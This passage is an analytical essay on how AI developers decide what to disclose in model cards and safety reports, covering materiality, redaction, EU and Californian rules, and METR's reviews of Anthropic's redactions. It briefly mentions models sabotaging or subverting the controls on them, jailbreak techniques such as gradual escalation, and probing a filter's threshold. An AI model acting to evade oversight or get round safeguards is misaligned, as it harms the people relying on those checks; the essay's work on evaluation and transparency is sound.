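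Counting how often information is used can mislead the company about its importance. Builders might look up the conversation limit every day, while a host might need the collection dates only once in three years but may then have to decide within hours whether to keep the model running. A month of page records would probably show nobody looking for those dates. The company could review past incidents, including those at other developers, to find such uses before they arise.

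Several rows could also describe the same firm at different times. A builder might read about performance in March, safeguards in April, and then nothing until an incident in November. If the company interviews the builder in March, it will hear mostly about performance. The company should speak to some firms more than once, or at least ask them to describe their last few uses of the documents from beginning to end.

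### When nobody has had the information

One objection to studying how people use documentation is that they can't use information they have never received. Only 17.4% of the model cards that Liang and colleagues analysed had a section on limitations, and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Someone studying how people used those cards would have found little use of either section and might have advised developers to leave them out. If they had followed that advice, the next study would have found even less use.

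Cards have since become more common, but many are still short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. Readers who are used to such cards may not think to ask for more. The objection also applies to people who might use a model in future or be affected by it, because they have left no support requests or download records to study.

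A record of failed uses partly answers the objection, because it shows some of the demand for details that the company has not supplied. But it only captures gaps that readers noticed. The 23-practitioner study suggests a way to find others. The researcher gave some people information that others lacked and looked at what difference it made. A developer can do the same with a prototype document.

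Suppose the invented company has never reported refusal rates by language. It could write two trial versions of its model card, one with these rates and one without, and ask builders to plan a Spanish-language service. If the builders who have the rates test the Spanish version more carefully or add another check, the company has found a use for the rates that its records could not have shown. The company can invent the figures, provided it tells participants, so the trial need not reveal any real weakness to an attacker.

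The company should also ask participants what they looked for and could not find, since a prototype contains only what the company's staff thought to include. People may not use what they say they want, so the company can add the missing detail to the next prototype and see whether anyone uses it. CDT recommends a similar process, in which a developer starts with the core information, tries it out in pilot projects, and asks readers what is missing and what they don't need.

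Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations get feedback from their audiences and test documents with them, as far as their objectives require. They suggest that organisations and audiences could even design the documents together. If an organisation has difficulty reaching its readers, they accept surveys, existing standards and industry publications as substitutes. These substitutes may be adequate for common uses, but they are likely to reproduce the gaps in the information developers already supply.

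To reach people other than its customers, the company could ask for comments on a draft from forum members and a consumer group that helps fraud victims. They may ask for things that no builder has mentioned, such as a way to find out whether the model learned from a particular person's posts. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to explain what input they received, whether they acted on it and why. If the company refuses the forum members' request, it should give its reasons so that they can argue with the decision.

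Trials and consultations take time, so the company can't run one for every detail. It could reserve them for details that may matter a great deal to someone and that few people have had a chance to use. A lack of observed use is fairly good evidence that few people need a detail if it has been public and easy to find for years, but it is hardly evidence if the company has always kept the detail internal.

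## Working out what information each use requires

The invented company can use a trial card to test whether builders would use refusal rates by language, but someone has to think of including those rates first. To find information worth testing, the company can start from a decision that a reader has to make and work out what the reader must know to make it well. This method doesn't depend on what readers have seen before, so it can uncover needs that a study of existing documentation would miss.

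For each decision, the company writes down the question the reader has to answer and the least detailed evidence that would answer it. It also notes how precise the evidence has to be and what event would make it out of date.

### From a decision to the evidence

Suppose a builder is planning a customer-service tool in English, Spanish and Polish. The builder will add its own check in any language where the model helps with more than 10% of requests for help with fraud. It therefore needs to know whether the model exceeds 10% in each language.

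The company tests the model with 500 requests in each language. The model helps with 3% of them in English, 5% in Spanish and 16% in Polish, an average of 8%. If the company published only the average, the builder would leave out the check in all three languages. The separate rates show that only Polish needs the check. The builder doesn't need the 1,500 test prompts to decide this, and they might be useful to a fraudster.

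The builder does need a short description of the prompts. If the company's staff wrote them in English and machine-translated them into Polish, the Polish result may reveal little about how the model treats a real Polish speaker. When a developer can't release a test dataset, Amironesei and Dunietz still want the developer to describe, as far as its objectives allow, the characteristics that readers will probably need to understand.

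The builder also needs the number of requests. If the prompts are roughly a random sample of the requests the tool will face, the 95% margin of error on a rate is about:

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of requests)

With a rate of 16% and 500 requests, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 13% and 19%, clearly above the builder's limit. With only 50 requests, the margin would be 10 points, and the builder couldn't tell which side of the limit the model was on. In either case, reporting the rate to a decimal place, as 16.0%, wouldn't help the builder.

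These rates go out of date when the company retrains the model. They also stop applying if the builder fine-tunes its own copy, which the company may never hear about. A documentation template by Chae and colleagues therefore includes a notice that safety results apply only to the release the developer tested. The company could add a similar notice beside its rates.

The table applies the same steps to this builder and to three readers who could not find what they needed earlier.

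| Decision | Question | Least detailed evidence | Precision | Out of date when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builder decides whether to add a fraud check in Polish | Does the model help with more than 10% of requests? | The Polish rate, the number of requests and how staff wrote them | Nearest percentage point | The company retrains the model or the builder fine-tunes it |
| A builder decides whether the model suits its booking software | How long can a conversation be? | The maximum length | Exact | The company changes the limit |
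| A host decides whether to suspend the model after someone plants false posts | Did the crawler copy the posts? | The forum's address and the date of copying | A day, or an hour if both events fell on the same day | The company trains on a new copy of the forum |
| An insurer's lawyers decide whether to approve the model | Who holds the rights to the forum posts? | The rights holders and the terms of use | Categories of rights holder, not each member | The terms change |

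The host's case shows why the company should follow the steps until it knows how precise the information must be. The company's crawler collected posts from 3 to 9 March. If someone planted the false posts on 6 March, publishing those two dates would not answer the host's question. The host needs the date on which the crawler copied one particular discussion, and the company could look that up without publishing a log of the whole crawl.

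The company could disclose even less by telling the host only whether the posts were in the training data. Whether that is enough depends on how much the host trusts the company. Any reader who doubts a developer needs either more detail or confirmation from an outsider who has seen the detail, such as an independent evaluator.

### Testing whether a detail is necessary

To decide whether an item belongs at a given disclosure level, the company can imagine removing it or making it less detailed. If a reasonable reader would then make a different decision, that reader needs the item. By this standard, the builder needs the Polish rate but not the prompts. An evaluator who wants to repeat the test does need the prompts, so the company could share them with the evaluator and keep them out of the public card.

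Company reporting has a similar idea, called materiality. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. This test is slightly wider, since information can influence a decision without reversing it. Including "obscuring" is useful here because an average of 8% is accurate but hides the result that matters to a Polish service.

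Which information is material depends on the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest that results on standard tests may help customers and AI researchers but probably mean little to investors or policymakers. They think high-level information, such as where a company's risks concentrate and who is responsible for managing them, is more likely to be material. Both argue from long experience of sustainability reporting rather than from a study of AI documentation. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, and their article promotes its draft disclosure recommendations.

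The necessity test can mislead a company that already knows the results. The builder might have launched in Spanish without a check even if it hadn't seen the 5% figure, so the figure looks unnecessary. But if the rate had been 30% and the builder hadn't known, it would have launched the same way. The company should consider what the reader would do across the range of plausible results. Otherwise it will tend to judge reassuring results unnecessary, and readers won't know whether a missing result was good or nobody ran the test.

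A company that tests items one at a time can also remove too much. Suppose the model card gives the refusal rate in long conversations and advises builders to add a check after ten messages. Many builders would add the check after reading either item, so each seems unnecessary while the other is there. If the company removed both, some builders would have no reason to add a check. After removing one item, the company should test the rest again.

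Reasonable readers also have different limits, so they need different levels of precision. "Under 10%" is precise enough for the builder, but a bank that tolerates only 1% needs a more precise figure. The company could publish that figure, or publish the range and give the bank the figure privately. If several hundred similar firms need it too, answering each one privately soon becomes more work than publishing it.

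The test works less well for readers who hold companies to account. A journalist may be deciding whether to investigate, and a company can't easily predict what would prompt that. The company also has an incentive to assume that journalists need very little information. Some details become informative only when compared with other companies', as IBM's and Writer's training costs did. For these readers, someone else's list of what to disclose may be a better guide than the company's own reasoning.

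### Ready-made lists

*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), by Richards and colleagues at IBM, describes how to decide what belongs in a FactSheet, IBM's name for a collection of facts about how a team built and tested an AI model or service. The team first asks the FactSheet's intended readers what they need, then asks its writers what they can supply. It drafts a template and fills it in as a trial. The writers then complete the template, and readers assess the result. The team can later adapt it for other audiences. The researchers had used the method for nearly two dozen models. The method puts readers' needs first, but it includes no rule for deciding which facts to withhold.

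The NIST draft lists the information to document in a basic template for models and in a stricter version called the default profile. The default profile divides the template's fields into more specific entries and is meant to suit many ordinary cases. An organisation can claim conformity with either.

| Field | Basic template | Default profile | A question it could answer about the invented model |
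|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Is this the version we downloaded? |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | Did the company design it for customer service? |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended | May we sell a product built on it? |
| Design | Optional | Recommended | What inputs does it accept? |
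| Training | Optional | Recommended | Did the company train it to refuse requests for fraud? |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | How often does it help with fraud in Polish? |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | How will we hear about an update? |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Which policies did the company follow? |

Amironesei and Dunietz left most of the basic template optional so that it would fit every context. As a result, the template recommends governance information but not test results, which is odd for builders because test results are more likely than governance information to change what they do. Even under the default profile, a developer could leave out every test result and still conform.

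Several details that the invented company's readers need are optional in the default profiles for models and datasets. They include results broken down by group, when a developer collected its data, and which earlier models it derived a new one from. A developer that left out the optional details would omit information that both the Polish service and the host need.

Some entries depend on circumstances, which brings them closer to the necessity test. For example, the default profile recommends an entry on performance limitations if testing has revealed limits that potential users might not find obvious. The invented model's weakness in long conversations is one such limit.

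Anyone can write a further profile for a particular field of use. The profile can make an optional entry compulsory but can't relax a requirement, and it can specify when a developer should or must leave information out. An association of banks could write a profile that requires developers to report refusal rates by language but leave out the prompts. The general template leaves the level of detail open, and this profile would settle it for a whole group of readers.

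The European Union's list also specifies who receives each item. Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act's documentation duties. The Code's Model Documentation Form marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the Act's name for companies that build the model into their own systems.

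The marks follow from what each recipient has to do. The Act's annexes list the computing resources and energy that a provider used in training among the items for authorities. The list for downstream providers includes the maximum size of the model's inputs, which is close to what the builder of the booking software couldn't find. When the AI Office asks for information, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary for its tasks or those of national authorities. All recipients must keep confidential information confidential.

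Signatories must also update the form when the relevant facts change, and keep earlier versions for ten years after they put the model on the market. An old version could help a deployer investigate a decision its software made two years ago.

The underlying duties have applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission fine these providers from 2 August 2026, and gives those whose models were on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Chae and colleagues explain that the exemption for free and open-source models requires the developer to publish information on the model's architecture and use as well as its parameters, and that a model card can often meet this requirement. An open model with no documentation may therefore not qualify.

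### What 500 model cards leave out

A list does not ensure that developers supply what readers need. Chae and colleagues checked the cards of their 500 popular models, ranked by downloads on 11 January 2026, for licences and acceptable use policies. They also searched for words associated with the twelve risk categories in NIST's guidance on generative AI.

Almost all the models (99.6%) had a card and 85% had an explicit licence. The researchers counted 75.2% as having safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% as having an acceptable use policy.

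The safety figures are probably too high. The word list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" could count as covering weapons. The list for information security includes "availability". Counting such words can't establish that a card contains a useful result.

Chae and colleagues also describe safety sections that rely on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without reporting what anyone tested or how the model failed. These warnings fail the necessity test because they are true of nearly every language model, so removing one would rarely change a reasonable reader's decision. The researchers' template has separate entries for how a model responds to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role-play and gradual escalation over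 several messages. A builder could use the entry on gradual escalation to decide whether long conversations need a check.

Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand doesn't explain this kind of documentation and that each developer's habits matter more. For example, cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. The comparison covers only very popular models, so it can't show whether they have better cards than obscure ones. Users may also still need the information, since they may choose a model for its performance and only later discover that the information is missing.

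The figure for use policies is low partly because some model documentation doesn't mention policies that exist. Alibaba had published a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences referred to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. A builder deciding whether it may offer medical advice with one of them could read the card and licence and never learn that the policy existed, a problem that a link would solve.

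Gaps in the records of upstream models are harder to fill. A developer may train a new model on text that an older model generated, or use the older model to grade the new model's answers. The new model can pick up the older one's behaviors, including which requests it refuses, even though the developer copied none of its parameters. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. They call this the "hidden heritage problem".

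Suppose researchers discover that an older model gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products, and the invented company had used that model to write some of its training examples. A builder could decide whether to test its own product for the same fault if the card named the older model and version and explained how the company had used it. The builder wouldn't need the training examples themselves.

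Chae and colleagues' template has entries for this information and for a rough estimate of how much training data came from upstream models. Such links matter more under the EU Code because when a company modifies someone else's model and becomes the provider of the new version, its documentation commitments cover only the modification. Readers have to find the original documentation for everything else.

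A longer template also has drawbacks. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research finding that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards have more technical readers than consumer notices do. This only partly answers the concern, because many technical readers skip long cards and the proposed template contains dozens of tick-boxes. A developer could use the template as a checklist of possible needs and publish only the entries that bear on a reader's decision.

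### Deploying a child-safety classifier

On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. The card shows more concretely what a deployer can do with test results. Platforms can already recognise known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material, but they need classifiers for images that nobody has identified before.

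Before this card appeared, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that safety engineers typically couldn't find out how often a classifier missed AI-generated images, whether it worked as well on video as on still images, or how its errors varied with gender and skin tone. According to the paper, teams without this information choose the wrong settings, put human reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes abandon the classifiers.

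Engineers often didn't know which of two methods a supplier used to detect images of child abuse. Some developers train a classifier on verified abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible. If the supplier named its method in one sentence, a platform using the combined method would know to look for a second tool that covers those cases.

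A platform has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an image. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent images, and trained staff have to review them. The platform therefore needs to estimate the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are abusive:

Precision = (detection rate × share abusive) ÷ [(detection rate × share abusive) + (false-alarm rate × share innocent)]

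A hypothetical classifier flags 80% of abusive images and 0.1% of innocent ones. In a test set of 1,000 images, half of them abusive, it would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag at most about one, so its precision would be over 99%. On a platform with a million uploads, ten of them abusive, it would make eight correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision would be below 1%. If the platform had planned its staffing from the test set's precision, it would have expected about eight reviews instead of about 1,000.

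The platform can avoid this mistake if the card gives the detection and false-alarm rates at different thresholds, because the platform can then combine them with its own estimate of how common abuse is among its uploads. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, reports that OpenAI explains in its card why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. According to ROOST, OpenAI also warns in the card that it hasn't tested the classifier on video, which a platform that hosts mainly video can act on without any figures.

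The results by group show differences that an average can hide. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test set resembles real uploads, a platform that relied on the classifier alone would give Black children less protection. A platform that knows about the gap can add other safeguards or send more images to human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other suppliers publish no comparable cards, so nobody can tell whether switching would help.

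The test images are illegal to possess in most places, so François and colleagues propose that a trusted body, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, hold a secure test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results by type of content and demographic group, which they could publish in a model card. Platforms and other readers could then compare products without seeing the images.

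The case for the card comes largely from people with a stake in it. Camille François, who helped write both articles about these cards, is the founding president of ROOST, which integrated the classifier into its moderation tool at launch. Their reasoning about how platforms could use the figures is convincing. But the card had been public for no more than eight days when they wrote, so they couldn't show that it had helped platforms choose better thresholds.

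### Needs that nobody listed

Few people writing the invented company's card would have thought of a host trying to work out when one forum discussion took place. The company can meet needs like this without publishing everything by giving readers a way to request more information.

The EU Code requires signatories to publish contact details through which downstream providers can request information. Signatories must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Downstream providers are entitled to information beyond the items on the form if they need it to understand the capabilities and limitations that matter for their systems, or to meet their own duties under the Act. Trade secrets and other confidential business information remain protected, so signatories and downstream providers may still disagree about what is necessary.

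The invented company could ask each requester what decision they face and when they must make it. It could then work from that decision to the least detailed evidence that would be sufficient. The deadline matters because a 14-day wait is too long for a host that must decide this afternoon whether to suspend a model. For incidents, the company needs a contact who can search its records the same day.

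This route favours readers who have a contract or know enough to notice that something is missing. The Code gives no right of request to a journalist or to a forum member whose posts are in the training data, but the company could accept their questions voluntarily. It could also publish a list of the tests it has run, without the results, so that readers know what they might ask for. When several builders ask the same question and nothing in the answer is sensitive, the company should put the answer on the public page for firms that didn't think to ask.

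The company can only answer a request with information it has. If its crawler recorded when the collection started and ended but not when it copied each discussion, nobody can answer the host's question. The company has to decide what to record before it knows who will ask, so its internal record needs to be more detailed than anything it currently plans to release.

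## Using summaries and redacted versions

The invented company's internal record will contain more than any one reader needs, and a fraudster could use some of it. The company has to summarize or redact the record for each audience without changing what readers would conclude. Its two managers disagree about whether builders need the full result, and they can test this by writing a reduced version and comparing it with the original.

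### Six ways to reduce a passage

The table shows six operations, each applied to an invented line from the company's records.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | "The model refused 81% of requests after twenty messages. Most failures followed a conversation about refunds." | "The model refused 81% of requests after twenty messages. [Sentence removed: public safety.]" |
| Generalise | "The filter blocks any answer with a fraud score above 0.72." | "The filter blocks answers that seem likely to help with fraud." |
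| Replace a figure with a range | "The model refused 81% of requests after twenty messages." | "The model refused between 75% and 85% of requests after twenty messages." |
| Aggregate | "Of the 95 failures, 41 involved fake invoices, 33 false refund claims and 21 romance scams." | "The model failed to refuse 95 of 500 requests, across three types of fraud." |
| Delay | "The filter does not read text inside images." | "We are repairing a weakness in the filter. We will describe it after the repair, or by 1 September at the latest." |
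| Move to a restricted annex | "The 500 test requests follow." | "The 500 test requests are in Annex B. Outside evaluators can apply to read it." |

Leaving a detail out protects it best, but legitimate readers lose it too. They usually lose less if the document describes the detail in general terms. For example, a builder can plan for the filter without knowing that its threshold is 0.72, but publishing that number could let someone with a copy of the filter test answers until one scored below it.

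The range in the table loses little precision, because the 81% result comes from 500 requests and already has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A builder that wants at least 90% can still see that the model falls short. A bank that requires 80% can't tell whether the model qualifies unless the company puts one end of the range at 80%. The range also does little to stop a fraudster, who mainly wants to know that long conversations work better.

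Aggregating the failures hides which type of fraud succeeds most often. But it does harm when readers need the separate results to make decisions. For example, an average of 8% hid the 16% that mattered to the Polish service.

A delay needs a deadline or an event that ends it. Otherwise, it can become an omission that nobody decided on. An annex preserves all the detail, but its value depends on who can access it. Small builders may not realise they can ask for access, even if evaluators know how to apply.

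### From the master copy to the public version

Suppose the company's test report contains this passage:

"Testers sent 500 requests for help with fraud. The model refused 96% when the request came in the first message and 81% when it came after twenty messages of ordinary conversation. Most failures followed a conversation about refunds. Builders whose customers hold long conversations should add their own check."

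The company keeps one complete master document and makes every other version from it. If staff maintained separate documents for customers and the public, they might correct a figure in one and forget the other.

Next, the staff mark each sensitive passage and write down why it is sensitive. For the sentence about refunds, they might write that a fraudster could use the topic to choose how to begin a conversation. They should record these reasons before editing anything, so that a reviewer can later compare each reason with the change.

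The third step is to make the smallest change that removes the danger. Only one word in the passage names the topic, so instead of deleting the whole passage, the company could write, "Most failures followed conversations about one particular topic." Builders would still learn that failures cluster by topic, which might prompt them to test the topics their own customers raise.

The company then checks that the conclusion still follows from the public version. A colleague who hasn't seen the full version can read the public one and say what they would do. Most builders would still add a check, but a builder that handles refunds might assume that the dangerous topic doesn't apply to it. The company could warn such builders privately. If the public evidence no longer supported the advice at all, the company would have to restore some detail or explain that the evidence is in the annex.

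The fifth step is to label the gap where it occurs with the kind of information removed, why it was removed, and where a qualified reader can find it. The label shouldn't reveal the removed detail, so "name of the refund topic removed" would be a poor label.

Finally, the company keeps the original and a record of each released version, its date and who approved it. It should also set a date to reconsider the change, since it may be able to restore the sentence once retraining has removed the weakness from the model.

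### Two graded schemes

A company with hundreds of items may not want to decide on each one from scratch. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the information a developer could give outside evaluators into three levels. These evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. The table lists some of the information in each level.

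| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites the developer excluded | Share of the data with both harmless and harmful uses | Detailed composition, selection methods and controlled searches of the data |
| Deployment settings | The model's standing instructions and the tools it can use | Non-public tool settings and sampling settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
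| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts of attempted attacks |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known vulnerabilities | Filter thresholds, design and measured performance | Direct access to the filters, and the prompts used in safety training |

Under this scheme, the invented company would tell a minimal-level evaluator that it has a filter, tell a substantial-level evaluator that the threshold is 0.72, and give a comprehensive-level evaluator the filter itself. At the minimal level, a developer may offer little more than a yes or no. For example, OpenAI formally confirmed to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

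An evaluator who knows how the developer ran its tests is less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. But a detailed transcript, if leaked, could reveal a weakness in a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the results, limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using accounts that expire and log what each person opens.

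The researchers pair each level of information with a level of access to the model. Minimal information goes with sending queries and reading answers, which might be enough for a minor update. Substantial information goes with some access to the model's internals, for a model significantly more capable than the last. Comprehensive information goes with full access, for a step change in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. The researchers believe these pairings correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice, but the Code doesn't define the standards in this much detail.

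The scheme describes a company's choice better than it helps the company choose. A company that puts security first chooses minimal disclosure, one that puts accurate evaluation first chooses comprehensive disclosure, and one that weighs them equally chooses a level in between, so two companies with identical models could choose different levels. The boundaries between levels are also inconsistent. Filter thresholds appear at both the substantial and comprehensive levels, and acceptable use policies appear at the comprehensive level even though all 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index stated publicly what uses they allow. A developer should treat the table as a starting list and examine individual items.

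Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a broader four-level disclosure ladder that covers the research record behind any claim about AI safety, including academic papers as well as companies' evaluations. The ladder is meant to reconcile openness with commercial confidentiality and with information hazards, which are facts that could cause harm if they spread. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, it comes with a procedure for settling disputes about such hazards.

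Navaie's code is meant to make claims auditable, so that an independent person could inspect and contest them. It doesn't certify that any system is safe. Auditability matters for redaction because readers who can't see the evidence depend on someone who can. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample this small the true share could be as high as 28%. Even so, independent checking seems to be uncommon in the research that companies might use as a model for their own reports.

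### What the rules allow and demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report.

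Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law therefore requires the last two steps of the procedure above. It doesn't explicitly require the smallest possible change, although the word "necessary" suggests it.

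SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A summary that reversed the meaning of a test result might breach this rule even if the developer had a valid reason to redact the details.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had its own list of acceptable reasons for redaction, including the privacy of employees and customers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. A large developer preparing documents now can therefore expect to use much the same procedure in both states.

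The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which covers only models that pose systemic risks, uses summaries instead of redacted full documents. Signatories publish summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a model report must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework.

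The Code's publication measure has no equivalent of California's rule about describing each redaction. A European reader may therefore be unable to tell where a summary's writers removed something.

Companies also set their own rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy for managing severe risks from its models, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model. It may redact or summarise results and information about safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The policy leaves room for other reasons, so a reader would need a label on each redaction to know why it was made.

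### Checking what a company removed

A redaction label gives the company's stated reason for removing something, but someone outside the company has to compare the full and redacted versions to check whether that reason is sound. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both versions and asked for public comments on its redactions.

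METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave?
- Balance: do the redactions fairly weigh the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: does anything missing bear on the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

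The reviewers found the redactions fairly small and thought Anthropic's two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, were justified on balance. They also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that the rest of the text was complete.

Some of the missing information did matter. METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, but Anthropic had removed that evidence. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR, which included an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The public learned what kind of evidence supported the claim, but not the estimate itself.

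METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined individual redactions more closely. The report, on Claude Opus 4.6, contained five, each with a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and the reviewers would have added operational security. They thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. It had therefore redacted more of that passage than necessary, which only someone with the full text could have noticed.

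However, such a review covers only what the company cut from the document. The same reviewers received private answers to more than two dozen questions, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that information in its report.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a section that had no redactions to assess but relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including a staff survey and internal monitoring. A company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out of a report, which would then look complete to readers. Reviewers should therefore also ask what evidence the writers used but didn't include.

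By November 2026, redactions had become more extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster, which could be a commercial reason, a safety reason or both. The evaluators published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, although they found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the content.

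Readers of that assessment have to trust the evaluators' judgement more than readers of the earlier reviews did. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A different evaluator might have reached another conclusion from the same evidence.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a related objection to relying on auditors. Cotra argues that no one can simply verify companies' claims yet, because the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods and the claims aren't standardised. She adds that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. This is a good reason to publish evidence about methods and risks when the case for withholding it is mainly commercial. It is a weaker reason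 to publish material like the invented company's 500 test requests, because outsiders can debate how to measure refusals without them.

Evaluators can at least say whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of this had changed the conclusions or the tone. A list like this takes a few lines and lets readers judge for themselves whether the missing items sound important.

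### Terms for embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outsiders to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic is therefore giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is tiered access in which evaluators must also turn what they see into something the public can use.

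The contract determines what outside reviewers may publish. For its review of the automated-research section that spring, METR accepted that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but Anthropic didn't use it or redact anything. The October arrangement gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

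Losing the veto matters because a company with a veto can suppress a report without anyone learning that it existed. But the right to redact can still be very broad. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In exchange, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with differing terms: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply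 because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

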